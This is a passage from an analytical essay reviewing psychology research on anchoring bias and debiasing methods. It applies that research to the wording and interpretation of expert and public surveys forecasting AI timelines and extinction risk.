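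But Röseler and colleagues also found problems with the adjustment theory. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor. In one of their four studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint of about half or twice the true figure, and some had only two minutes for 30 rivers. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, but the time limit made no significant difference. People with the time limit worked faster but did not report feeling more rushed, which is a weakness of the study. The other three studies found no effect of time either, and the four studies together included 898 people.

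This doesn't undo the results for car experts or public-sector workers, whose estimates moved whatever the reason, but it makes it harder to predict who else the prompt will work on. If anchoring works through selective accessibility, the prompt should do little for an AI researcher who has already weighed the counterarguments. If people instead adjust too little from the anchor, the prompt may work by making them think longer and indicating which way to move, so even a well-informed person might shift. That would only partly help, because they would shift whether or not their first answer was biased.

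Knowing which way to adjust an estimate is probably not enough to correct for an anchor. In the metastudy, telling people whether the anchor was too high or too low had little or no effect. So the reasons a consider-the-opposite prompt asks for may account for at least part of its effect.

### Warnings and rewards

Warnings and rewards do little to reduce anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which offering a prize for the best estimate failed, as did warning people which way the number would distort their answers.

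Motivation did seem to reduce anchoring in a 1983 experiment, where people who expected others to evaluate their answers were less influenced by the anchor. But Mussweiler and colleagues point out that its questions were about combined probabilities, which people can work out if they try. Motivation helps when effort can produce the answer. It doesn't help much with estimating the number of African countries in the United Nations if you don't know it, and I doubt it helps much with predicting the year in which AI will outperform people at every task.

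Some psychologists thought that warnings and rewards might still work on anchors that people produce for themselves. For example, someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and adjust downwards because they know that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. Epley and Gilovich (2005) argued in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* that this adjustment takes effort, so a warning or a reward might make people adjust more. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) argued that the distinction between self-produced and provided anchors was unnecessary, because people make an effort to adjust from both.

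Epley and Gilovich's evidence that warnings help people adjust from their own anchors has not held up. If it had, a simple warning might be enough for AI experts, whose anchors are often their own earlier estimates. Röseler and colleagues (2024) ran three replications with 657 people in total and found that neither kind of anchoring depended on whether people were warned, whether they were under cognitive load or how much they enjoyed thinking hard. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, part of a public record of replications, lists another failed replication from 2021, in which warnings again did not help people adjust from their own anchors.

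The cognitive load result conflicts with the metastudy, where load made anchoring stronger. Röseler and colleagues advise caution about any claim that a particular condition strengthens or weakens anchoring, and that caution should extend to consider-the-opposite. Consider-the-opposite is, however, supported by a large experiment in which both scenarios gave results in the same direction.

The vodka case also differs from an AI forecast because people who start from 0°C know it is wrong for vodka and are only unsure how far to move. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI in 2032 thinks 2032 is right, so a warning about anchoring gives that researcher no reason to doubt it.

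### A second number

Another approach is to show people a number on the other side. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, analysed answers from 388 Czech speakers who estimated quantities such as a donkey's weight in kilograms. Some first estimated the weight of an elephant and others the weight of a fox, and their own first answer acted as the anchor. The elephant group's estimates for the donkey were 0.25 standard deviations higher than the fox group's.

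Other participants estimated both animals before the donkey. The second animal cancelled the effect of the first and may have slightly overcorrected. People who considered the fox and then the elephant gave answers 0.12 standard deviations above those of people who saw no anchor, compared with 0.02 for the reverse order. This difference could be chance, but if it is real, the later number has slightly more influence. A survey that tried to balance an early date for human-level AI with a late one would need to vary their order.

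Bahník and colleagues also tested their own remedy, in which people mentally estimated the weights of both the fox and the elephant and pictured the two figures on a scale before giving the anchor estimate. The gap fell from 0.25 to about 0.05, a fifth of its original size. They think it is unlikely that the two animals acted as opposite anchors and cancelled out, because estimating one animal shifted people's estimates of the next one, and the mental exercise caused no such shift.

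Nominally, this beats every consider-the-opposite result in the table above. But the original gap was less than a third of the average in the meta-analysis, so there was little to remove, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.05 to 0.36. The exercise also has to come before the anchor. If the anchor is a number in a survey question, the survey can easily ask about the earliest and latest plausible dates first, but this is impossible if the anchor is an estimate that someone settled on three years ago.

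### Training

Training may reduce anchoring more than any prompt, but it takes much longer. *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) describes two programmes that Morewedge and colleagues tested in 2015. A 30-minute video that explains anchoring and two other biases, with acted examples, produced medium-sized reductions in each bias. A computer game that takes about an hour produced large reductions. Its players try to clear their employer of a crime, make estimates along the way, and get feedback after each level on how biased they were. Yoon and colleagues note that some training effects have lasted as long as three months.

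The game teaches players to consider alternative anchors and explanations, so it includes something close to consider-the-opposite. It adds practice questions and personal feedback, which Yoon and colleagues think make training more effective. They also tested whether people could learn by watching someone else play. In a three-hour laboratory session, 277 people either played the game, watched another participant play live on their own screen, watched the video or had no training. Across their experiments, watching others improved people's judgements more than practice alone and could be as effective as explaining the biases to them.

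Participants in this kind of study take a test of the same biases immediately after the training, so they probably have a good idea of what the test measures. A forecaster answering an ordinary survey question months later has no such cue. The "medium" and "large" effects here also aren't comparable with the d values in the experiment on public-sector workers. The d values describe how far one group's estimates moved, while the training effects describe changes in scores on a test of bias.

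Training doesn't always work. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which an educational programme for public employees failed to overcome anchoring, and a 2016 study by Adame in which consider-the-opposite worked online as part of a training course. Their own results suggest that the course isn't necessary, since typing two reasons was enough to reduce the gap. An hour of training is unrealistic for a survey that thousands of busy researchers answer voluntarily. It might suit a small standing panel, though panellists would get very little feedback on their long-range AI forecasts, unlike on practice questions.

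### How many reasons to ask for

Asking people to consider more alternatives could backfire. In the hindsight study described earlier, listing ten ways a war could have ended differently made students more confident that the real outcome had been likely. Listing two had no reliable effect.

Sanna and colleagues had found much the same in an earlier experiment with 56 students. Students who didn't know who had won gave the side they were judging a 55% chance of winning. Those who knew the outcome and listed two ways the losers could have won gave the losers 45%, which was not reliably different from 55%. Those who tried to list ten ways managed about seven on average, more than any other group, but gave the losers only 24%, the lowest estimate.

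Some evidence supports Sanna and colleagues' explanation that students took the difficulty of filling a long list as a sign that there was little to put on it. In the later experiment, the harder students found the task, the more likely they thought the real outcome had been, with a correlation of 0.78. Similarly, in earlier work on self-image, people who recalled twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. The result reversed when they could blame the difficulty on background music.

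How people explain the difficulty of thinking of alternatives also affects hindsight bias. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked people for four or twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have turned out differently. Asking for twelve increased hindsight bias, except among people who put the difficulty down to their own lack of knowledge, whose bias tended to fall.

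These experiments are about hindsight, and asking for a long list of reasons might not backfire in the same way against an anchor. Nagtegaal and colleagues still checked for this risk by testing their wording on six academics and public employees. The first two reasons came easily, but most people slowed down on the third, so the researchers asked for two. The car experts, who were given no set number, also averaged two.

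Asking for two reasons is probably about right for AI researchers too, and asking for too many may be riskier with them than with students. A student who can't think of a tenth reason can put it down to not knowing much about the Gurkhas, but an AI expert is unlikely to blame ignorance and so may decide that the missing reasons don't exist.

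## Does it still work on people who know the subject and hold a firm view?

Consider-the-opposite can reduce an anchor's effect on specialists only if the anchor affects them. In experiments, experience in a field has not reliably protected people from anchors, although knowing the typical figures has. Considering an alternative can also change the judgement of people who already hold a strong opinion, if they find the alternative plausible, but the change isn't always an improvement.

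### Estate agents, judges and doctors

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to value houses in Tucson, Arizona. *Anchoring and Adjustment* gives the results for a house officially appraised at $135,000. Each agent spent 20 minutes looking round it and had a ten-page packet of the information agents normally use, including recent sales nearby. The packets differed only in the listing price.

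| Listing price | Average appraisal | Average recommended selling price |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 |

Appraisals were $14,550 higher at the highest listing price than at the lowest. This gives an anchoring index of 0.49, the same as the average Jacowitz and Kahneman found among ordinary volunteers. Nearly all of the rise came between the two lowest prices, so the agents may have had a maximum value in mind regardless of the listing price, but only a dozen or so agents saw each price. One in ten agents named the listing price among their three main considerations.

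A listing price is at least relevant to a house's value, but irrelevant numbers can sway experts too. In a 2006 experiment, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave judges and prosecutors a summary of a rape case along with an unrelated number, and their views on the sentence moved towards that number. Townson (2019), in *The Anchoring Effect*, also describes a study by Englich in which the sentence a prosecutor asked for shifted the one the defence lawyer then recommended, even though defence lawyers have good reason to resist the prosecutor's number.

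In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found large anchoring effects on doctors' and patients' judgements, and making the doctors accountable for their answers didn't help. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups nevertheless chose the same treatments. That is more reassuring in medicine, where the treatment is what matters, than in a survey of AI researchers, where the estimate itself is the result.

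Townson's thesis is a meta-analysis of 84 results from 9,813 people. It expresses each result as a correlation between the anchor people saw and the answer they gave, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In several fields, the same researchers tested both experts and non-experts:

| Field | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, first experiment | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| House prices, second experiment | 0.52 | 0.60 |
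| Finance | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Medicine | 0.73 | 0.29 |

The estate agents were only slightly less anchored than the amateurs who valued the same houses. Finance professionals were much less anchored than amateurs. Doctors were much more anchored than patients, but Brewer and colleagues tested the two groups in separate studies.

Across the whole collection, Townson found stronger anchoring among experts, with an average correlation of 0.50 in 14 expert samples and 0.38 in 50 amateur ones. But two studies account for most of this difference. The 191 doctors, about a quarter of all the experts, had the highest correlation of any expert group, while the largest amateur sample, with 725 people, had a correlation of only 0.20. Without those two studies, the averages are about 0.43 and 0.40, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the experts and amateurs also answered different questions. The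 thesis is therefore weak evidence that expertise makes anchoring worse, but better evidence that a professional title offers little protection against it.

### Knowing the figures

Experts differ from novices in many ways besides knowledge, so Mayer and Rebholz, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, created the expertise themselves. They trained some participants on a perceptual estimation task, left the others untrained, and then showed everyone anchors. In two preregistered experiments with 567 people, the anchors influenced the trained participants less. Extreme anchors had more effect than moderate ones on both groups.

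The preprint *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* interprets the results as mostly consistent with a version of the adjustment theory in which people have a range of plausible values in mind. Experts presumably have a narrower range, so an anchor would have less room to move their answers. This would also fit the estate agents' appraisals, which stopped rising once the listing price got high enough.

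Not all knowledge narrows the range. In one experiment, 106 students briefly studied information about 16 African countries. One group saw each country with its population. A second saw the countries and populations in separate lists, so they could tell how large African countries tend to be but not which population belonged to which country. A third saw the countries ranked by population, without figures, and a fourth learned only the capital cities. The students then estimated the populations of six of the countries after an anchor of either 8 million or 70 million.

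The students who had seen population figures were less anchored, even if they didn't know which figure belonged to which country. Those who had learned the ranking were as strongly anchored as those who had learned the capitals, although they ranked the countries much more accurately. In an earlier experiment with 52 students, learning the populations of 12 countries also made them less anchored on countries they hadn't studied.

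AI researchers may be more like the students who learned the ranking. They know a lot about how milestones compare, and most would probably agree that AI will match skilled programmers before it can do every job that people do. But they have few past cases from which to estimate how many years such steps take, and none from which to estimate how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Their knowledge should help them put milestones in order and reject absurd dates, but it may not help them choose between 2032 and 2045.

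This could also explain why Chapman and Johnson's students were more anchored after listing their own health habits, which gave them more to draw on but no more precise a sense of the answer. Chapman and Johnson cite earlier work in which the people least certain of an answer were the most anchored. On that view, a well-founded sense of the right figure protects an expert from anchoring.

### A subject people have already thought about

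The estate agents and judges were experts, but they had no opinion about the particular question until someone asked them, because the agents had never seen the house and the judges had never read the case. AI researchers usually already have an opinion about when AI will outperform people, so surveys on subjects people have already thought about are more relevant.

Plous chose nuclear war for his survey in the 1980s because people were familiar with the subject and worried about it. Most anchoring experiments had used questions that nobody cared about, such as the share of soap operas on a particular television network. Familiarity and worry did not seem to protect his respondents from the anchor. Asking for the chance that a war wouldn't happen, instead of the chance that it would, also made no significant difference. Townson's thesis reports a correlation of 0.47 between anchor and answer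 in a sample of 1,000 people, somewhat above the average of 0.40 for all 84 results.

Nuclear war resembles AI catastrophe in that nobody can look up the answer, and forecasters get no feedback because the event hasn't happened. But few of Plous's respondents had probably ever put a number on the chance of nuclear war, even if they had thought about it. An AI researcher who has told colleagues and journalists for years that the chance of catastrophe is 20% can simply repeat that number. The survey is probably a better guide to researchers who worry about AI risk but have never had to quantify it.

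### People with strong opinions

An instruction to consider the opposite may fail with people who hold strong opinions because they are good at dismissing evidence against their views. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* that people with strong opinions on social issues tend to accept evidence that agrees with them at face value and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. Taber and Lodge found the same in two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, described in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. Participants argued against the opposing side's points as they read them and accepted their own side's uncritically. When they could choose what to read, they looked for arguments that confirmed their views. Their attitudes hardened as a result, especially if they were already strong.

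Researchers disagree about how often people become more extreme. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a later article on the 1979 result, distinguishes moderate people who become extreme from neutral people who settle on a moderate view. By that standard, polarisation after reading mixed evidence does happen, but infrequently. Still, Taber and Lodge would expect a researcher with a strong view on AI timelines to become more extreme.

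In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tried to correct this kind of bias in two experiments with 150 participants in all. In one, people with strong views on capital punishment judged new evidence about it. In the other, people tested their first impressions of someone's personality. Some participants got an explicit instruction to consider the opposite, and others got materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. The researchers asked a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

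In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected people's judgements more than asking them to be fair. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) adds that the request for fairness did not reduce the bias at all. This is hard to explain as participants trying to please the experimenters, because a request to be fair makes it very plain what the experimenters want and should then have worked at least as well. Like warnings about anchors, the request probably failed because people who think they are already being fair see nothing to change. Imagining the opposite result gives them something specific to do.

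This is the best evidence that the technique can reach people with firm opinions, but it doesn't show that they will change those opinions. Participants judged new evidence or decided what information to look for, rather than listing objections to a number they had already settled on. AI researchers filling in a survey usually see no new evidence, so the experiments apply more directly to researchers reading a paper that contradicts their timeline. If considering the opposite helps people read such papers more impartially, the benefit might appear gradually over several years of forecasts.

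### The alternative has to be plausible

Hirt and Markman's own experiments are about a related bias, in which people who explain why something might happen come to think it more likely. Researchers often correct this by having people explain the opposite outcome as well. Hirt and Markman wanted to know whether explaining some other outcome would also work.

The researchers recruited 115 baseball fans in May and June 1993, early in the season, and gave them detailed reports on the seven teams in one division of the National League. Most of the fans then imagined that the Montreal Expos had won the division and wrote down why that might have happened. Some then did the same for a second team. For some of them this was the St. Louis Cardinals or the Chicago Cubs, who had a reasonable chance of winning. For others it was the Florida Marlins, who were in their first season and were ranked last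 by almost all the fans who had explained nothing. Finally, everyone estimated the chance that the Expos would win.

| What the fans explained | Average estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

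Explaining a plausible rival's victory removed all or most of the bias. Explaining a Marlins victory had no reliable effect, and these fans were almost as confident in their prediction as those who had explained only an Expos victory. Among all the fans who explained a second team's victory, those who gave that team a lower chance gave the Expos a higher one, with a correlation of 0.43.

Explaining a plausible rival also made fans think more widely. They moved the Philadelphia Phillies from about third to second in their predicted rankings, although the instructions never mentioned the Phillies. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and were the obvious alternative to the Expos.

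An alternative can help even if it is far from the opposite. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, some people explained both a narrow win and a wide win for the same team in a game. They still remembered mostly facts in that team's favour, but their predictions no longer favoured it. This is hard to explain by selective accessibility, which implies that people who remember mostly facts favouring one team should also favour it in their predictions. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise that the outcome is less predictable than they had thought, so they start to consider other possibilities.

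A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2032 may find 2100 as implausible as the fans found a Marlins victory. In that case, explaining how it could take until 2100 would not change the forecast, but explaining how it could take until 2045 might. The car experts had trouble arguing against a price they found reasonable, so researchers may find it easier to explain why a different answer could be right than to say what is wrong with their own. The fans who picked their own second team did as well as any group, which suggests that respondents could choose the alternative themselves.

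The baseball result is less encouraging about views that people already hold. The fans who had explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, and the successful exercises brought the other groups back to about that level but no lower. Yet 46% was probably too high. The same fans ranked the Phillies, who went on to win, slightly above the Expos, so if they gave the Phillies a similar chance, they left less than 10% for the other five teams combined. The exercises undid a bias that the researchers had just created and left the fans' own view about the same. No group explained a rival's victory without first explaining an Expos one, so the experiment can't show how the exercise would have affected the fans' own view if aimed at it directly.

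Knowledge did help in one respect. Among fans who explained only an Expos victory, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.41), so they had less bias for the second explanation to remove.

### Anchors that people supply themselves

People can also supply their own anchors, as when they start from 0°C to estimate the freezing point of vodka. Townson mentions an experiment in which most people estimated when George Washington was first elected president by starting from 1776, the year of American independence.

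Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) found in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* that both self-generated and supplied anchors influenced people's estimates, and that warnings weakened neither effect. Coming up with the number yourself therefore does not prevent anchoring.

People's own estimates may still distort their judgment less than estimates they get from others. Chapman and Johnson describe a 1991 study by Block and Harper in which people gave a range they thought contained the right answer. The ranges were more accurate when people first made their own best guess than when they saw someone else's. Chapman and Johnson think this is because coming up with an answer involves considering some alternatives. The same might apply to an AI timeline that a researcher worked out personally, but not to one they picked up from a colleague.

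### A simple model

The effect of an anchor on someone with a held view can be written as a weighted average:

estimate = w × supplied anchor + (1 − w) × held view

The weight w runs from 0, when the person ignores the anchor, to 1, when they repeat it. If two groups hold the same view on average but see different anchors, that view cancels out when we subtract one group's average estimate from the other's. The anchoring gap that remains is w times the distance between the anchors, so w is the anchoring index. It was 0.49 for the estate agents and 0.47 for the car experts who gave no reasons.

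Suppose a researcher expects human-level AI in 2035, and a survey question mentions 2047. If w, the weight the researcher gives to the mentioned year, is 0.5, they answer 2041, six years later than they would have without that mention. If w is 0.1, they answer 2036.2, which is 1.2 years later.

Now suppose the survey asks for two reasons why 2047 may be too late. Going by the public-sector workers' results, the prompt might roughly halve w. But reasons for an earlier date may also move the held view, as they moved the Würzburg students' estimates whichever anchor they had seen. If they move it two years earlier, to 2033, the results are:

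| Weight on the anchor | Answer without the prompt | Answer with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, falling to 0.25 | 2041 | 2036.5 |
| 0.1, falling to 0.05 | 2036.2 | 2033.7 |

If 2035 was a sound judgement, the prompt greatly helps the strongly anchored researcher, cutting their error from six years to 1.5. It doesn't help the weakly anchored researcher, whose forecast goes from 1.2 years too late to 1.3 years too early. The two-year shift is made up, but any such shift matters more as w gets smaller, because there is less anchoring to remove and the held view makes up more of the answer.

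If 2035 wasn't a sound judgement, the prompt could help even when w is zero. Moving to 2033 brings the researcher closer to the right forecast if the evidence supported 2031, but further from it if the evidence supported 2040. We can't tell which it supported from the forecast alone.

Nobody seems to have measured w among AI researchers. It is probably small for those who have given the same forecast many times and larger for those giving one for the first time. It also depends on the anchor. Among the legal studies in Townson's meta-analysis, the average correlation was 0.47 when accompanying information made the anchor relevant and 0.31 when it made the anchor irrelevant. AI researchers mostly meet relevant anchors, such as a colleague's forecast or a survey median, and some movement towards these may be reasonable.

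The model also treats the held view as fixed before the anchor appears, which is too simple. If a researcher repeatedly sees the same forecast and moves a tenth of the way towards it each time, their original view will make up only about 35% of their opinion after ten encounters (0.9^10). By then, most of the anchor's influence is already in the held view. Asking for reasons against the number in the survey question would barely reduce that influence, and the researcher would have no reason to think of their own forecast as anchored.

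## Which numbers can anchor forecasts of AI timelines and risk?

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly numbers anchor AI researchers. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that asked for the same forecast in two different ways. The answers often differ a lot, sometimes because a number in the question influences the estimate and sometimes because the two wordings lead people to answer different questions. Consider-the-opposite prompts can help only in the first case, because listing reasons why 2047 may be too late doesn't correct a respondent's misunderstanding of what is supposed to happen in 2047.

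### Asking for a year or a probability

The survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 was the third round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Since the first round, in 2016, the survey has used both the fixed-years wording, which asks for probabilities, and the fixed-probabilities wording, which asks for years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the two "logically equivalent", since both ask for points on the same curve. But the wording affected how the 352 researchers in that first round answered every forecasting question.

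The wording effect was still there in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who got the fixed-years wording gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years (by about 2057), while those who got the other wording gave it a 50% chance within 17 years (by about 2040). The headline date of 2047 gives both wordings equal weight. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between 2022 and 2023. The wording did not cause that move, though, because both rounds combined the two versions in the same way.

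The years listed in a question probably don't act as anchors in the usual sense. A respondent who sees "20 years" answers with a percentage, and in the Toronto study described earlier, a dollar amount barely affected answers given as percentages. The list of years might still have an effect by suggesting a reasonable range. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 50 years may feel that the first deserves a low probability and the last a high one, but a person who expects the milestone in five years would have to give high probabilities for all three. Giving some respondents much nearer years than others would test this. The 2016 survey used 10, 25 and 50 years and the 2023 survey usually used 10, 20 and 50, which are too similar for a comparison between them to test it.

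Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. People's accuracy in the first forecasting survey predicted their accuracy in the fifth much better with fixed probabilities (a correlation of 0.58) than with fixed values (0.26), though the fixed-probabilities format also confused some people, who gave contradictory answers. This format is therefore better at identifying good forecasters, which is a reason to trust it somewhat more, but the result doesn't show that 2040 is a better forecast than 2057.

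The 2023 round is now three years old, but no later round seems to have appeared, and Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts in early 2026. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly newer survey that used both wordings on a different subject. In May 2024, it asked 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view.

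With fixed dates, the median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. With fixed probabilities, the median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The year 2100 was therefore paired with 70% in one version and 90% in the other. However, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the wordings (p = 0.88). That test appears to pool the researchers with 825 members of the public, so it could have missed an effect among the researchers alone.

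Respondents to the fixed-probabilities version also could not answer "never", a fault unrelated to anchoring. Researchers on average gave a 29% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and someone who thinks that cannot honestly name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that the missing option made the forecasts earlier. Adding a "never" option would fix this, but asking people for reasons against their answer would not.

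### Tasks and occupations

A much larger gap separates two questions that sound almost the same. High-level machine intelligence, as defined earlier, is about tasks. "Full automation of labor" means that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. The researchers put them generations apart:

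| Round | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations, but they offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought that automating an occupation involves physical work and automating a task doesn't. Others may have forecast when employers would actually replace their workers, although the question asked only about feasibility. Under each explanation, respondents were answering different questions, so the gap would be due to ambiguity.

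Another possible reason is closer to anchoring. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. In the 2016 round, researchers who had studied in North America expected machines to match truck drivers in about 11 years and AI researchers in about 124. Respondents who had just given a date like the second one would probably not put full automation before it, so their own earlier answer would have served as the anchor.

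But those preliminary questions also resemble a one-sided consider-the-opposite prompt, because naming a job that machines will struggle with is a good way to find reasons why an early date may be wrong. In 2023 respondents most often suggested jobs in computing and mathematics, close to their own work. If the exercise explains even a third of the 69 years, then a few sentences of thinking can move AI researchers' forecasts by decades, though not necessarily closer to the truth. We can't tell from the survey how much the exercise contributed, because everyone who got the question about occupations did it.

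*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) quotes a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, who found that writers had reported the experts' date for automating tasks far more widely than their later date for automating occupations. Adamczewski pooled the two questions and got a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of one median year. This would also give readers a less convenient anchor.

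### One in fifteen million

The largest wording effect comes from members of the public. As part of its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

The Institute then gave the same people a different form, which listed ten events with their known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn one day becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure had fallen by a factor of 750,000.

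Neither answer looks like a considered estimate. The second implies that the end of humanity is 50 times less likely than death by lightning, which was on the list the respondents saw. In the podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, says that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He also mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at perhaps 15%.

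The form changed two things at once, the scale and the examples, so the survey filled only two of the four cells needed to separate them:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not asked |
| "1 in X" | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

The scale alone could matter because people who write percentages tend to use whole numbers, so their lowest answer above zero is usually 1%. On the "1 in X" scale, they can make X as large as they like. The examples could matter because a list containing lightning and presidents makes tiny probabilities seem normal. Readers disagreed in the comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Institute's summary of the tournament. One expected the scale to have an effect even with minimal examples, since people mostly see odds of 1 in a million in things like lotteries. Another suspected that the examples were responsible,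 and proposed giving some people the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others a "1 in X" form with more common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

A later follow-up suggests that the examples caused some of the fall. Karger said in the episode that when the Institute cut the lowest probabilities from the list and asked the public again, several people chose the lowest number left. He didn't say how many, so it's unclear how much of the fall they account for. They may have badly misjudged the risk, or may just have wanted to say that it was very low.

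Respondents who only meant that the risk was very low weren't quite anchored. They read the list as a rating scale and marked the bottom, as someone else might write 1% to mean "hardly any chance", so they had no numerical estimate for an anchor to distort. Asking them why the risk may be higher would produce an argument about AI, but it wouldn't give them a feel for how small 1 in 30 million is. But someone who looked at the lightning figure, decided that extinction was less likely and moved down a bit was anchored in the way Tversky and Kahneman described, and the prompt might work on them.

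### Would experts be affected too?

An Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity under the same announcement, thought the question format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. The employee reasoned that most of the experts already had views on these subjects, so the format would change their answers less, and that superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities.

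This is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. The commenter who had raised the issue replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker among superforecasters and still transform their estimates. The public's estimate fell by almost six orders of magnitude. If the experts' estimates fell by a tenth as many, they would shrink by a factor of about four. Their 6% chance of extinction would become about 1.5%, which would close most of the gap between them and the superforecasters.

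The argument that experts have considered views also fits some experts better than others. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes a strong interest in extinction risk, so many of them had probably seen such numbers before. There is no reason to expect the same of a typical author at an AI conference. Wording did change those authors' forecasts of dates, but by a factor of two in years, which is tiny compared with the change in the public's probabilities.

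Nobody had tried the two forms on experts or superforecasters when Karger spoke in September 2024, and no published test seems to have followed. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which sets out the Institute's ideas for future tournaments, includes a plan to look for better ways of asking about rare events. Karger describes one such project, led by Pavel Atanasov, that can check answers against known frequencies, such as the number of people killed by lightning. After a few hundred participants, some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold.

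### A forecast of what forecasters will say

In 2025 the experts on the Institute's standing panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. The Institute's report wrongly said that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress, and many other people have misread the question too.

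An expert's own probability for a scenario can be very different from the share of panellists they expect to choose it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. The panel won't be unanimous, so the expert expects 80% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The predicted share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%, more than double the expert's own probability. A footnote in the report described a third question, the probability that the panellists would choose the rapid scenario.

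Readers on a forum for effective altruists spotted the error in November 2025, and the Institute corrected the wording, but the panellists had already answered. At least one of them, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The Institute defended the format by arguing that researchers can score a prediction about a vote, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. Karger also replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. Still, no debiasing prompt would fix the error behind the 23%, because a panellist who lists two good reasons why progress might be slower can still be answering the wrong question.

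The same question may also have contained an anchor. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the slow scenario was already ambitious, with household robots able to make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. If the slowest option involves that much progress, panellists may treat it as the sensible minimum and place the other two accordingly. This worry is reasonable, but confirming it would take an experiment with a less ambitious slow scenario.

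The Forecasting Research Institute's newer question about artificial general intelligence is clearer because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. But a forecast of 2050 still combines a view about AI with a view about how easily other experts will be persuaded. The definition also isn't entirely consistent. The main text of the Institute's spring 2026 results requires a system to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote mentions "top human performance", which is a harder test.

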